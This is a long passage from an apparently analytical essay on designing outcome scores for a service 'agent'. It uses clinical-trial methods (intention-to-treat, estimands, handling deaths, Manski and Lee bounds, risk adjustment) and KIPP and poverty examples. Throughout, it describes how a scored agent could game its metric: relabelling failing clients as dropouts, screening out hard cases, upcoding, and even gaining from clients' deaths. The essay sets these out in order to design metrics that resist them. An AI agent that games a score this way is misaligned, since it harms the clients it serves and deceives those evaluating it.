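| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% |

The survival gap between men who took their pills faithfully and those who didn't is even larger for placebo than for clofibrate, though placebo should not affect survival. The faithful men must have been more likely to survive anyway, so the first row alone does not show that clofibrate saved lives. The trial's investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start, but this only reduced the gap in the placebo arm from 13.1 to 9.4 percentage points.

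Comparing the men in each arm who took at least 80 per cent of their pills (15.0 against 15.1 per cent) gives the right answer here partly by luck, because about a third of the men in each arm took fewer. If side effects had made the frailer men stop taking clofibrate, its remaining users would have looked healthier than the remaining placebo users. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, warns that this bias is a particular problem when the reasons for stopping differ between arms.

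Leaving out even 3 per cent of a trial arm can matter. Researchers assigned 2,789 men to placebo, and 20.9 per cent of them died. Furberg gives the arm's death rate as 19.4 per cent, a point and a half lower, because that figure covers only the 1,813 good pill-takers and the 882 others. The two rates imply that about 60 of the 94 missing men died.

Other trials show the same pattern. In a trial of aspirin after a heart attack, about 22 per cent of poor pill-takers died in each arm, compared with 6.1 per cent of good pill-takers on aspirin and 5.1 per cent on placebo. According to *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes*, one study found that people who reliably took their placebo had better outcomes for road and workplace accidents. An agent scored only on clients who follow its programme would therefore look effective even if the programme did nothing. It could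 also raise its score by classing people who were doing badly as dropouts.

Better statistics may remove much of this bias. Murray and Hernán adjusted for changes in the men's health during the trial, such as new angina or heart failure, and the gap in the placebo arm fell to 2.5 points. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) used a different model and estimated the gap at almost exactly zero, but the 95 per cent interval, from −12.2 to 13.2 points, was wide enough to include the original gap. The method also needed 39 characteristics measured at the start, and clinics measured most of them again every four months. Few people who score schools or job centres have such records.

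### From Bradford Hill to estimands

Researchers followed the intention-to-treat rule before it had a name. In 1936 Joseph Bell began a trial of a whooping cough vaccine in Norfolk, Virginia. Some families refused the vaccine and others could obtain it elsewhere, so he compared the two groups of children as he had originally selected them. Chalmers and colleagues also quote the epidemiologist Richard Doll, who warned in the late 1950s against excluding a patient who died before treatment had properly begun, because no researcher would think of removing a similar patient from the control group.

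At a 1959 conference on trials in Vienna, the statistician Peter Armitage discussed a comparison of surgery with radiotherapy for cancer. Surgeons would find some tumours inoperable, but nobody would identify the equivalent patients in the radiotherapy group. Dropping the inoperable patients would therefore remove the worst cases from the surgery group only. Armitage added that doctors choose between attempting surgery and giving radiotherapy, and that comparing the complete groups tests those two policies.

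Hill put the phrase "intention to treat" into his textbook in 1961. He allowed some exclusions, for instance when a laboratory test showed that a patient in either arm had never had the disease. The French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch were more reluctant, accepting the approach only if the protocol defined the strategy under study that way. Otherwise, they regarded departures from the protocol as a sign of poor research. Forty years after Vienna, surveys of leading medical journals found that only about half of trial reports had followed the principle, as Chalmers and colleagues note.

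The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes guidelines for drug trials, endorsed intention-to-treat in its E9 guideline of the late 1990s. Its later addendum, E9(R1), comes closer to what Schwartz and Lellouch wanted. ICH adopted it in November 2019 and Europe implemented it in 2020, according to ECRIN's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020). Under the addendum, researchers must define the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, and specify how they will handle intercurrent events, such as a patient stopping or switching treatment. ICON's *Addendum Issued on Estimands and Sensitivity Analyses* (2018) lists the five permitted strategies. The table uses the example of a patient who stops taking the drug in week 4 of a 12-week pain trial, and its last column shows whether a drug maker could gain from her stopping.

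| Strategy | How researchers count her | Could her stopping flatter the drug? |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use her actual pain in week 12 | Only if she really has less pain as a result |
| Composite | Count stopping as a failure | No |
| Hypothetical | Estimate her week-12 pain had she continued | Yes, if the estimate is too optimistic |
| Principal stratum | Estimate the effect only for people who would continue in either arm | Yes, because she drops out of the question |
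| While on treatment | Use her pain up to week 4 | Yes, if she would have got worse later |

Intention-to-treat corresponds to the treatment-policy strategy. The draft addendum that FDA, the American drug regulator, published for comment questioned whether this strategy always measures the effect that doctors and regulators most need to know. A patient who wants to know what a drug will do if she takes it is asking a different question from a health service deciding whether to offer it.

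The addendum did not settle how researchers should choose which intercurrent events to list. EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), from a working group on estimands, reports no consensus on whether to choose them by frequency or clinical importance. Some statisticians point out that the treatment-policy strategy can cover events that nobody listed or foresaw, while the other four strategies require a list. This is a considerable advantage when scoring an agent that may find new ways to make people leave. According to ECA's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*, the addendum also calls for researchers to report how many intercurrent events occurred in each arm and when, so readers can see whether one arm lost people faster.

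### "Modified" intention-to-treat and run-in periods

Many researchers claim to follow the rule while excluding people after randomisation. They often call this "modified intention-to-treat", which has no standard definition. A typical version includes only patients who took at least one dose and came back for at least one measurement. A patient who felt so ill after the first dose that she never returned would be left out of the results.

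Abraha, Cherubini and colleagues (2015), in *Deviation from intention to treat analysis in randomised trials*, tested whether trials that deviate from intention-to-treat report larger benefits. They classified 310 trials from 43 reviews by the analysis described in their reports, which was standard intention-to-treat in 84 and a deviation from it in 118. The other 108 reports did not mention the approach. They then compared trials of similar treatments using odds ratios, the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a lower number means a larger benefit. After adjustment for sample size, funding and other features, odds ratios in the trials that deviated were on average 0.80 times those in the standard trials (95 per cent interval 0.69 to 0.94). If the odds ratio in standard trials of a drug were 0.75, the expected ratio in trials that deviated would be about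 0.60.

The exclusions may not have caused the difference, because adjusting for whether a trial had excluded patients after randomisation barely changed the result. Researchers who modify the rule may also make other choices that favour their treatment. Later reviews add little independent evidence. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) cites only the study by Abraha and colleagues for the link with modified intention-to-treat, and a 2022 review, *Extension of the Composite Quality Score (CQS) as an appraisal tool*, still relies on that study alone. The 2016 review also found that trials with more than 20 per cent dropout did not report larger effects than the rest.

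A run-in period removes people before randomisation, so a trial can exclude them and still follow intention-to-treat. In the Coronary Drug Project, every candidate took placebo for two months, and only men who took at least 80 per cent of their pills could enter. Both arms came from this selected group, so the selection did not bias the comparison between them. But the results described the sort of men who take their pills, and a third of them still fell below 80 per cent later. A run-in on the real drug can also remove people who tolerate it badly, and the trial will then understate the drug's side effects.

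An agent scored on its average could use a run-in period to screen out people likely to lower that average. As with a fixed cohort, someone other than the agent has to control who gets in, and in a trial they also have to control who goes to which arm. Early trials often assigned patients alternately to two treatments, so doctors who could predict the next assignment could steer particular patients towards one arm. Hill's team at the Medical Research Council hid the assignments in sealed envelopes to prevent this.

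Researchers can honestly reduce dropouts by randomising as late as possible. Chalmers and colleagues describe a surgeon who had a silver coin sterilised with his scalpels and tossed it only after opening the patient's abdomen and confirming the diagnosis.

### People nobody can trace

A scorer can assign every person to the right agent and still lack outcomes for some of them. Missing outcomes differ from stopping treatment, because a patient who stops can still report outcomes, and from death, after which an outcome such as quality of life is undefined rather than unknown. Researchers often fill the gaps with estimates (imputation) and still call the analysis intention-to-treat. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns that imputation avoids bias only under strong assumptions about why the data are missing.

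Bounds show how much depends on those assumptions. If every outcome must lie between $a$ and $b$, and the scorer has traced a share $r$ of an arm and found a mean of $m$, the mean for the whole arm must lie between

$$rm+(1-r)a \quad\text{and}\quad rm+(1-r)b.$$

Suppose a job-training trial has 100 people in each arm. Researchers trace 90 in the training arm, of whom 60 have jobs, and 80 in the comparison arm, of whom 44 have jobs. Among the people traced, training seems to raise employment by 11.7 points, from 55 to 66.7 per cent. But depending on how many of the untraced people have jobs, the true rate is between 60 and 70 per cent in the training arm and between 44 and 64 per cent in the comparison arm. The effect could therefore be from −4 to 26 points. These limits are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski.

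Another economist, David Lee, developed a method that gives narrower bounds by assuming that assignment affects tracing in one direction only. In this example, assignment to training may make people traceable but never makes them untraceable. The people traced in the training arm then include ten whom researchers could not have traced in the other arm. If all ten have jobs, removing them leaves 50 of 80 employed (62.5 per cent), and if none do, it leaves 60 of 80 (75 per cent). The effect is therefore between 7.5 and 20 percentage points, but only for people whom researchers could trace whichever arm they were in.

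Paying the agent on the lower Manski bound gives it a strong reason to keep in touch with people, because that bound counts every missing client as a failure and every missing person in the comparison group as a success. This can be harsh on an agent whose clients move often, but losing touch with people can never raise its score.

### Scoring schools by lottery offer

American charter schools receive public money but run themselves almost as freely as private schools. When too many pupils apply, many of these schools must hold a lottery, which gives researchers a randomised trial. Shanker Blog's *Student Attrition Is A Core Feature Of School Choice, Not A Bug* describes the common criticism that charter schools "counsel out" pupils who are doing badly. If researchers compare everyone who won a place with everyone who lost, a winner who never enrols, or who leaves after a month, stays in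 the winners' average, so the school does not improve its result merely by making weak pupils leave.

*Who Benefits from KIPP?* (Angrist, Dynarski and colleagues, 2010) applied this method to a school in Lynn, Massachusetts, that belongs to the Knowledge Is Power Program (KIPP), a large network of charter schools with long days and strict rules. Of 457 applicants in the 2005 to 2008 lotteries, 69 per cent received an offer and 54 per cent enrolled. By the time they sat the state tests, lottery winners had spent about 1.2 years more at the school than losers and scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher in maths. The team used the complier formula with years of attendance instead of whether a student attended, and estimated a gain of 0.35 standard deviations for each year at the school.

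The study also shows how easily a record of assignment can be lost. For some applicants, the school's spreadsheets had replaced the lottery result with whether the child enrolled, which would turn an intention-to-treat comparison into an as-treated one. The researchers reviewed the records with school staff to correct this. They also found similar results when they analysed only fourth-grade applicants, for whom they thought the problem was less serious.

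Missing scores could still have biased the result. The researchers found about 85 per cent of the expected scores for losers and about 90 per cent for winners. Under Lee's assumption, about one in 18 of the winners' scores would have been missing if those applicants had lost. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, trimming that share from the top or the bottom would move the winners' average by about 0.12. The maths gain for winners would still be between about 0.28 and 0.52. This calculation leaves out applicants who never appeared in the state's records, mostly from private schools, but the results were similar for applicants from Lynn's public schools alone.

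In Education Next (2014), Nichols-Barrer, Gill and colleagues examined which pupils left and joined 19 KIPP middle schools. About 34 per cent of pupils left early, the same share as at nearby comparison schools, and at both kinds of school the leavers had lower earlier scores than the pupils who stayed. The main difference was that pupils who joined KIPP late had scored about 0.15 standard deviations above the district average in fourth grade, whereas late joiners at the comparison schools had scored 0.29 below it. A served average would therefore make KIPP look better than it was, even though its pupils left no more often than others. A comparison of lottery winners and losers from the entry grade excludes late joiners.

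Selection can still give a school one advantage, because if weaker pupils leave and stronger ones replace them, the lottery winners who stay may learn more from their classmates. That gain is real, but not every school can swap weaker pupils for stronger ones. Using the largest published estimates of such effects, the researchers put the advantage at 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations after four years, at most a third of KIPP's total effect. They also noted that much of KIPP's effect appeared in the first year, before any replacements had arrived.

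A later study by the research company Mathematica followed applicants to KIPP middle schools into adulthood. Lottery winners and losers completed four-year degrees at about the same rate, 22 per cent (Chalkbeat, 2023). Pupils who attended both a KIPP middle school and a KIPP high school did far better, and KIPP's officials emphasised this result. But no lottery decided who stayed for high school, so the pupils who stayed may already have been more likely to finish college.

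Dilution alone cannot explain the result for lottery winners. According to Arnold Ventures, a foundation that funds evaluations, 16 per cent of the losers later enrolled in a KIPP school. That would shrink a real difference between winners and losers. The usual correction divides the difference by the share of compliers (students who enrol only if they win), but a difference of roughly zero stays roughly zero. If KIPP high schools raise completion as much as the second result suggests, the lottery winners as a group should have shown some of the gain, unless few of them went on to a KIPP high school or the rest did worse.

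### Diluted benefits and hidden harms

Intention-to-treat analysis mixes people who received a treatment with people who did not, which is the obvious complaint against it. The biochemist Richard Feinman, whom Chalmers and colleagues quote, called it "counter-intuitive if not completely irrational". The mixing usually makes a treatment's effect look smaller, so a drug that works well may seem hardly worth taking if half the patients in the trial stopped taking it.

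Armitage replied that patients will probably give up the drug in ordinary use too, so a health service should expect the smaller figure. This is persuasive when people in the trial behave as they would outside it, but less so when they stop taking the drug because they doubt an unproven treatment. The reply is stronger for scoring an agent, because a school that loses half its pupils has helped fewer children and its score should reflect that.

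The complaint is more serious when a trial is testing whether a treatment does harm. Suppose a drug causes four extra deaths for every 100 people who take it, and half the patients stop taking it before it can hurt them. The intention-to-treat comparison shows two extra deaths per 100, which a trial may be too small to detect. Murray and Hernán call the intention-to-treat effect misleading in trials designed to detect harm. An agent could likewise appear safe because its clients mostly ignore it.

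Dilution can even help an inferior treatment pass a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers try to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. Suppose the old drug cures 80 per cent of people who take it, the new one cures 60 per cent, and 40 per cent recover with neither. If half the patients in each arm stop taking their drug too early to benefit, the recovery rates become 60 and 50 per cent. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 10, so the new drug would pass if the trial allowed a gap of 12. EFPIA (2018), the European drug industry's trade association, objected to the draft addendum, arguing that data from patients who had stopped treatment favour a finding of no difference. The maker of a weak drug would then have little reason to help patients keep taking it.

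Dropping the patients who stopped would bring back the bias found in the Coronary Drug Project. Reporting the effect on compliers alongside the intention-to-treat effect is better. In the drug example, dividing two extra deaths by one half gives the four, provided that patients who stop early escape the harm. The division also doubles the uncertainty, so detecting a rare harm still requires a larger trial.

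## Scoring members who die

Even if a scorer closes the list, traces everyone on it and credits each person to the right agent under the intention-to-treat rule, some people may have no outcome to enter. If two of the five hard clients die during the year, their wellbeing on 31 December is undefined, not just unknown. Statisticians call this truncation by death.

If the other eight clients stay as they were, leaving out the two who died gives an average of 52/8, or 6.5. Entering 4, the last recorded value for each of the two, gives 6.0, and entering zero gives 5.2. The average was 6.0 before the deaths, so the agent is rewarded for them under the first rule, unaffected under the second and penalised under the third.

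If the scorer enters a value $v$ for a dead member and keeps all $n$ people in the denominator, the death of someone who would have scored $x$ changes the average by $(v-x)/n$, so the agent gains from the death of anyone who would have scored below $v$. Leaving dead members out has the same effect as entering the survivors' mean for them, here 6.5, which is a high value. The last-value rule is neutral only if a member's condition would have stayed the same. If a member would have declined from 4 to 2 by December, death before the decline keeps the 4 in the average and raises the average by 0.2.

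Medical researchers often leave patients who died out of their analyses. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* (Pham, Kahan and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of trials in leading journals. The review found that readers were less often able to tell how a trial had handled deaths than how it had handled any other event, in many cases because the researchers had excluded the patients who died.

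### One cancer trial under five rules

Pham and colleagues applied several rules for scoring patients who died to SCORAD, a trial of radiotherapy for people whose cancer had spread and was compressing the spinal canal. One arm received a single dose and the other several doses over five days. Patients rated their general health from 0 to 100. By the eight-week assessment, 138 of 345 patients in the single-dose arm and 129 of 341 in the other had died. Another 171 were alive but had given no rating, so the researchers estimated their ratings statistically.

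| Rule for patients who died | What it assumes | Single dose minus several doses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the rating they would have given if alive | The recorded data account for how they differed from survivors | −4.04 |
| Enter 0 | Death is equivalent to the worst possible rating | −3.25 |
| Use the last rating before death | Nothing after that rating matters | −3.70 |
| Average the ratings while alive | Length of life does not matter | −2.86 |
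| Compare survivors only | Neither treatment changes who survives | −3.78 |

The 95 per cent interval for every estimate includes zero, so the choice of rule did not affect the conclusion. This is unsurprising because the two arms had similar death rates. The first row is also hard to interpret. Pham and colleagues point out that it is unclear how patients with advanced cancer could have avoided death, and their health would presumably depend on how they avoided it.

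### When treatment changes who survives

The choice of rule matters much more when a treatment saves some people and kills others. Donald Rubin's *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (2006) gives an invented example with four kinds of patient. Each number is the group's average quality of life.

| Share of patients | If treated | If untreated |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Live, 900 | Live, 700 |
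| 40% | Live, 600 | Die |
| 20% | Die | Live, 800 |
| 20% | Die | Die |

Treatment raises survival from 40 to 60 per cent and improves quality of life by 200 points for people who would survive with or without it. But the average among survivors is 700 with treatment and 750 without it, so a researcher who compares survivors would conclude that treatment makes life worse. The treated average is lower because it includes people in poor health who would have died without treatment.

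Scoring death as zero reverses the result, giving 420 with treatment and 300 without. If death is scored as $v$, the advantage of treatment is $120-0.2v$, so treatment scores higher only if $v$ is below 600. Rubin remarks that a frail 90-year-old might prefer a quality of life of 600 to death, while an Olympic athlete might not.

### Composite and worst-rank scores

A composite endpoint combines death and the outcome of interest in one measure. The simplest version scores each death as zero. A worst-rank score ranks every patient who died below every survivor, so researchers have to decide only that death is worse than any living state, not how much worse.

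*Functional Loss and Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* describes two ways of scoring deaths in trials for ALS, a fatal disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. One common method gives everyone who dies the lowest possible score for physical function. Another ranks all patients together, with the first to die lowest and the survivor with the best function highest. *Exploring efficacy and safety of oral Pirfenidone for progressive, non-IPF lung fibrosis*, a lung disease trial, also gave the earliest death the worst rank.

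If everyone in Rubin's example had their group's average quality of life, a randomly chosen treated patient would have a 56 per cent chance of outranking a randomly chosen untreated one, counting ties as half. This figure combines the effects on survival and quality of life, so a reader cannot tell which produced it. The ranking may make little difference when few patients die. *Methods for Addressing Missing Patient-Reported Outcome Data in Longitudinal Clinical Trials* found that ranking death last did not materially change the conclusions of two dialysis trials, which had 15 and 3 deaths after a year.

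An agent scored by ranks never gains from a death, but it may lose the incentive to make some real improvements. Raising a client from 4 to 7 doesn't change the agent's score if nobody else has a value between those two.

Composite scores can also go wrong if death isn't given the worst value. *PRECIOUS*, the analysis plan for a trial in elderly stroke patients, aimed to score death one unit worse than any living value. It scored death as 6 on a disability scale from 0 to 5, where higher is worse, and as −1 on a health rating from 0 to 100. However, it scored death as 0 on the EQ-5D-5L, a quality-of-life questionnaire whose scores in the plan ran from −0.5 to 1, so the death of a patient at −0.5 would raise the average. The plan may have followed the usual convention for this questionnaire, in which 0 represents death and negative scores represent states that people consider worse than death,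 but that convention can't guarantee that death always lowers the score.

### Quality-adjusted survival time

A scorer can also add up quality of life over the time each person lives. If $q(t)$ is a person's quality of life at time $t$, and the scorer counts it as zero after death, the total over a follow-up period of length $H$ is

$$\int_0^H q(t)\,dt.$$

Someone who spends a whole year at 4 contributes 4 client-years of wellbeing, and someone who dies halfway through contributes 2. If both hard clients die at midyear, the average over all ten clients is 5.6. Dividing each person's total by the time they lived would remove the deaths' effect on the score, because half a year at 4 would count the same as a full year. The fourth row of the SCORAD table uses this rule.

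The total penalises early deaths more than late ones, but it leaves out any years lost after follow-up ends. If the two clients die on 1 December, the average is about 5.93, so the agent loses less than a tenth of a point even if both would have lived another 40 years. To count those years, the scorer has to estimate how long each person would have lived and how well. The method also treats death as a gain whenever $q(t)$ would have been negative.

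### People who would survive either way

Rubin prefers to compare quality of life only among people who would survive under either treatment, the first group in his example. His method, principal stratification, groups people by what would happen to them under each treatment rather than by what did happen. The treatment someone receives cannot change their group, so the 200-point gain comes from comparing the same people under two conditions. This comparison answers the sensible scientific question of whether the treatment improves life for people who will be alive in any case.

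Researchers cannot see who belongs to this group, because they observe each person under only one treatment. Without assumptions, the data in Rubin's example are consistent with any effect from −200 to 200 points. If researchers assume that treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it, the range narrows to −150 to 0. That assumption is false in the example, and the narrower range excludes the true effect. Good measurements taken before treatment help more. In a trial of an ALS drug on which Rubin advised, patients' lung capacity at the start and its rate of decline strongly predicted both survival and later quality of life.

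In SCORAD, Pham and colleagues could use all survivors as a stand-in for this group by assuming that the choice of radiotherapy did not affect survival. They say the data can test this assumption, because it implies similar death rates in the two arms. But the rates would also be similar if one treatment saved as many people as it killed, so the test can refute the assumption but cannot prove it.

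The effect among people who would survive either way is seriously flawed as an incentive, because it gives no weight to the 20 per cent of patients whom the treatment kills or the 40 per cent whom it saves. If the 40 per cent instead died with or without treatment, treatment would halve survival, from 40 to 20 per cent, and the effect would still be +200.

An agent can even raise this score by causing deaths. Suppose all ten of our clients would survive without the agent, and the agent improves the lives of eight of them by one point each and does nothing for the other two. Its average effect is 0.8. If it instead causes the deaths of those two, they no longer belong to the group that would survive with or without the agent, and the average effect rises to 1.0. In a trial the group is fixed because the two treatments are fixed, but an agent that chooses how to act also determines who is in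 the group.

This matters for methods that use the measure to choose treatments. Park and Lu (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death*, evaluate and learn sequences of treatment decisions from the outcomes of people who would survive under every treatment. *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death* (2026) adds survival rates for the different groups and lets the decision-maker set constraints on survival, so that a treatment policy cannot improve quality of life at the expense of more deaths than the decision-maker allows. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) addresses how the group who would survive under every treatment can change as follow-up lengthens, since a person who would survive one year under either treatment may not survive five.

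### The mortality paradox in poverty statistics

National poverty rates have the same flaw as an average over survivors. The usual rate is the share of living people whose income falls below a poverty line, so it drops when a poor person dies. In *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003) called this "glaring paradox" the mortality paradox. Poor people tend to die younger, so the bias is systematic.

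Their remedy is to count everyone who would be alive today if they had lived to some reference age, such as 80. This adds people who died early, but not people who never existed. Suppose ten people hold ten fixed incomes, two of them below the poverty line, and one successor takes over each income when its holder dies. The poor live for 40 years and the others for 80. The ordinary poverty rate is 20 per cent. But each living poor person succeeded one who died early and would otherwise still be alive, so the corrected rate is 4 out of 12, or 33 per cent.

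The scorer then has to assign an income to the dead. Kanbur and Mukherjee require it to be positive and no higher than what the person earned while alive, and they do not let someone who was never poor in life be counted as poor after death. If the person's income was steady, assigning that same income makes the measure neutral to the death, while assigning less adds a penalty.

Kanbur and Mukherjee illustrate the penalty for early death with two invented populations and a reference lifespan of 100 years. In the first, 20 per cent of people are poor and live for 50 years; in the second, 15 per cent are poor and live for 30. If the poor are assigned an income of zero for the years after death, the corrected poverty measures are 10 and 10.5 per cent, so the second population becomes the poorer one. The poor earn exactly the subsistence income while alive, so both corrected figures come entirely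 from the years after death. They also warn that lowering the reference lifespan from 80 to 70 could change the ranking of real populations.

In *Measuring Poverty Without The Mortality Paradox*, Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthière (2011) estimated the correction for Belgians aged 60 and over. They enlarged each income group to the size it would have had with the life expectancy of the richest group in Flanders. Belgium had no mortality tables by income, so they extrapolated from tables by education. They tried different incomes for the people they had added.

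| Who counts | Original poverty line | Recalculated poverty line |
|---|---|---|
| Living people only | 20.8% | – |
| Dead people added at their past income | 21.7% | 20.5% |
| Dead people added at an income of zero | 29.0% | 27.3% |

Adding back the missing poor raises the poverty rate by only about one percentage point. That rise disappears if the poverty line is 60 per cent of median income, because adding poor people lowers the median. Counting everyone who died early as poor raises the rate more, from 21.7 to 29.0 per cent at the original line. The people this adds had incomes above the line, and they make up about a quarter of those counted as poor in the highest estimate.

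Lefebvre and colleagues treat early death as a form of poverty, whatever the person earned. This can reverse comparisons between groups. In Wallonia, the ordinary poverty rate was 21.6 per cent for older women and 18.9 per cent for older men. When early deaths were counted as poverty, the men's rate was higher, at 31.9 per cent against 29.4 per cent for the women, because the men died younger.

Another objection is that people's incomes would have been different if the missing poor had lived. The same economists studied this in *Premature mortality and poverty measurement in an OLG economy* (2019). In their model, extra survivors leave less capital per worker, which lowers wages, but people who expect to live longer save more, which raises them. Applied to France from 1820 to 2010, the model still gave higher poverty rates once the missing people were included. An agent's clients can affect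 each other in a similar way. When one dies, staff have more time for the rest, and entering a value for the dead client does not remove that benefit from the others' scores.

### What value to enter for death

Rubin objects to assigning any score to members who die, because this assumes that researchers know how to trade quality of life against death, and the trade-off may differ from person to person. He is estimating an effect, so he can leave the score undefined, but someone who has to pay an agent on a single score cannot. Leaving dead clients out of the average is equivalent to giving them the survivors' mean.

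Lefebvre and colleagues would base the value on people's own preferences, setting it at the income at which a person would be indifferent between living and dying. They argue that a lower value would overstate the harm of death and a higher one would understate it. Their estimate was 284 euros, against a poverty line of 10,236 euros. But they derived it from a standard formula for wellbeing and the average income in their data, assuming that everyone had the same preferences, and did not ask anyone how they valued being alive.

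Economists who only want to count the poor may not need to assign the dead a precise value. An abstract from the Tinbergen Institute describes a measure which assumes only that a person who died early is no better off than a poor one, which is easier to accept. Lefebvre and colleagues got a poverty rate of 29.0 per cent whether they assigned the dead 284 euros or nothing, because both are below the poverty line. Baland and Decerf, with Guilhem Cassan, estimated in *Too Young to Die* that ignoring premature deaths understated total deprivation in the world in 2014 by at least 30 per cent.

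Even this weaker assumption can be disputed. Kanbur and Mukherjee acknowledge in a footnote that one might think death releases a poor person from misery. Similarly, the EQ-5D-5L gives negative scores to very poor health states that are judged worse than death.

Averaging wellbeing requires giving death an exact value, which also determines how much improvement in other clients can make up for a death. If death counts as zero, losing a client at 4 lowers the average of a ten-person cohort by 0.4, and the agent can offset this by raising four other clients by one point each. If death counts as −10, the agent needs 14 points of improvement. A low value therefore protects clients from an agent that can easily produce small improvements, but it also rewards the agent for prolonging the life of someone in severe pain who wants to die.

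Few questionnaires define a score for death, according to *Statistical methods and graphical displays of quality of life with survival outcomes*. Pham and colleagues think that choosing one requires clinical judgement and input from patients. In *Prioritizing attributes of approaches to analyzing patient-centered outcomes*, Bahti, Kahan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 31 people, including statisticians, clinicians, former patients and relatives, about trials in intensive care. The respondents agreed that a method for handling deaths should be accurate, easy to interpret, useful for care and relevant to patients. The survey did not ask them to choose a method, and only eight of them had personal experience of critical illness.

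Clients could instead state in advance which conditions they would consider worse than death. This would account for the differences that worry Rubin, but it would give the agent a reason to influence what clients say, so someone else would have to record their wishes, preferably before the agent meets them.

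## Risk-adjusted outcome scores

An agent can still avoid hard clients before the scorer draws up the list, even under fixed cohorts and intention-to-treat accounting. Risk adjustment reduces the incentive to do this by comparing each client's outcome with those of similar people instead of with everyone's.

The scorer first fits a model, usually a regression, to past records from many agents. The model predicts each client's outcome from recorded features such as age, diagnosis or schooling, and this prediction is the client's expected outcome. If client $i$ has outcome $y_i$ and expected outcome $e_i$, the observed-minus-expected score for $n$ clients is

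$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(y_i-e_i).$$

The observed-to-expected ratio is $\sum y_i/\sum e_i$. Hospital statisticians often use it for deaths, so a ratio below 1 means that fewer patients died than predicted. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients with a predicted risk of death of 1 per cent and 10 patients with a predicted risk of 11 per cent. The model predicts 0.9 + 1.1 = 2 deaths, so if three patients die, the ratio is 1.5. Multiplying the ratio by the death rate for all surgeons gives this surgeon's risk-adjusted rate.

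In the running example, the model predicts 8 for an easy client and 4 for a hard one.

| What the agent does | Served average | Average expected outcome | Observed minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Raises every hard client from 4 to 5 | 6.5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Drops two hard clients who score 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Drops two hard clients who score 2 | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Records two easy clients as hard | 6 | 5.2 | 0.8 |

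Dropping two typical hard clients no longer raises the score, because the expected average rises as much as the served average. In the fourth row, the hard clients actually score 6, 6, 4, 2 and 2. They still average 4, but dropping the two lowest raises the agent's score as much as helping all five would. The last row shows upcoding, which means recording people as harder to help than comparable people would be recorded. Upcoding raises the score more than the real improvement does. Health insurers have a similar incentive when Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, adjusts their payments for diagnoses.

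Risk adjustment also changes the incentive to admit the woman at 2 whom the agent could raise to 5. Admitting her lowered the served average, but if the model predicts 4 for her, admitting her raises the risk-adjusted score from 0 to 1/11. If the agent could raise her only to 3, admitting her would lower the score by 1/11, even though she would be better off.

### Selection on unrecorded features

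Let $d$ be a client's outcome minus her expected outcome, and let $D$ be the average of these differences across all $n$ clients. Dropping her changes the score by $(D-d)/(n-1)$, so the agent gains by dropping any client whose difference is below average. Dropping one of the clients at 2 raises the score by 2/9, the same gain as dropping a typical hard client under the served average.

Better models reduce this gain slowly. A model that explains 75 per cent of the variation in outcomes only halves the standard deviation of the gaps between outcomes and predictions, because that standard deviation is proportional to the square root of the unexplained share. The agent can exploit only the gaps it can foresee, but people who meet a client usually learn things that a database leaves out.

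*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of two patients with diabetes. A model may record the diagnosis accurately for both, but the one with the more severe case will probably do worse, and a surgeon can tell them apart. The paper adds two reasons why a surgeon might avoid sick patients even without this extra information. If skill matters most in difficult cases, a poor surgeon can get results similar to a good one's by operating only on healthy people. A surgeon may also fear bad luck. A patient with a 20 per cent risk of death adds about eight times as much variance to the number of deaths as one with a 2 per cent risk, and a surgeon may lose more from a terrible ranking than he would gain from an excellent one.

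When deaths are rare, luck has a large effect on a surgeon's death rate. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* collected the adjusted death rates of 614 heart surgeons from reports by five American states. The rates averaged 1.68 per cent and ranged from 0 to 16.98 per cent. A surgeon of average skill who operates on 100 typical patients has an 18 per cent chance of losing none and a 9 per cent chance of losing at least four, which is more than double the average rate.

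Surgeons look beyond recorded features when choosing patients. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* examined one heart surgery unit, which did not operate on 12.8 per cent of the people referred to it. The surgeons considered two-thirds of the patients they turned down too risky. Yet many rejected patients had low scores, between 1 and 4, on EuroSCORE, a standard measure of surgical risk. The rejected patients died sooner than those who had surgery, but nobody knows how they would have fared with an operation. The surgeons may have been protecting patients rather than their own records, but they could use what they know beyond the score for either purpose.

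### Heart-surgery report cards in New York and Pennsylvania

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's risk-adjusted death rate for coronary artery bypass surgery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both hospital and surgeon rates in November of that year. Early studies credited New York's report cards with large improvements in care. But these studies followed only patients who had the operation, so surgeons could have produced some of the improvement by choosing healthier patients.

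Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by also studying elderly people who went to hospital with a heart attack. A bypass is usually a planned operation, which a surgeon can decline, but a heart attack is an emergency, and patients nearly always stay at the hospital where they first arrive. The researchers used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups of states would have changed in the same way without report cards. The researchers used hospital spending on each patient in the previous year to measure how sick patients were before treatment. The table shows how average spending changed between 1990 and 1994, adjusted for inflation.

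| Patients | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
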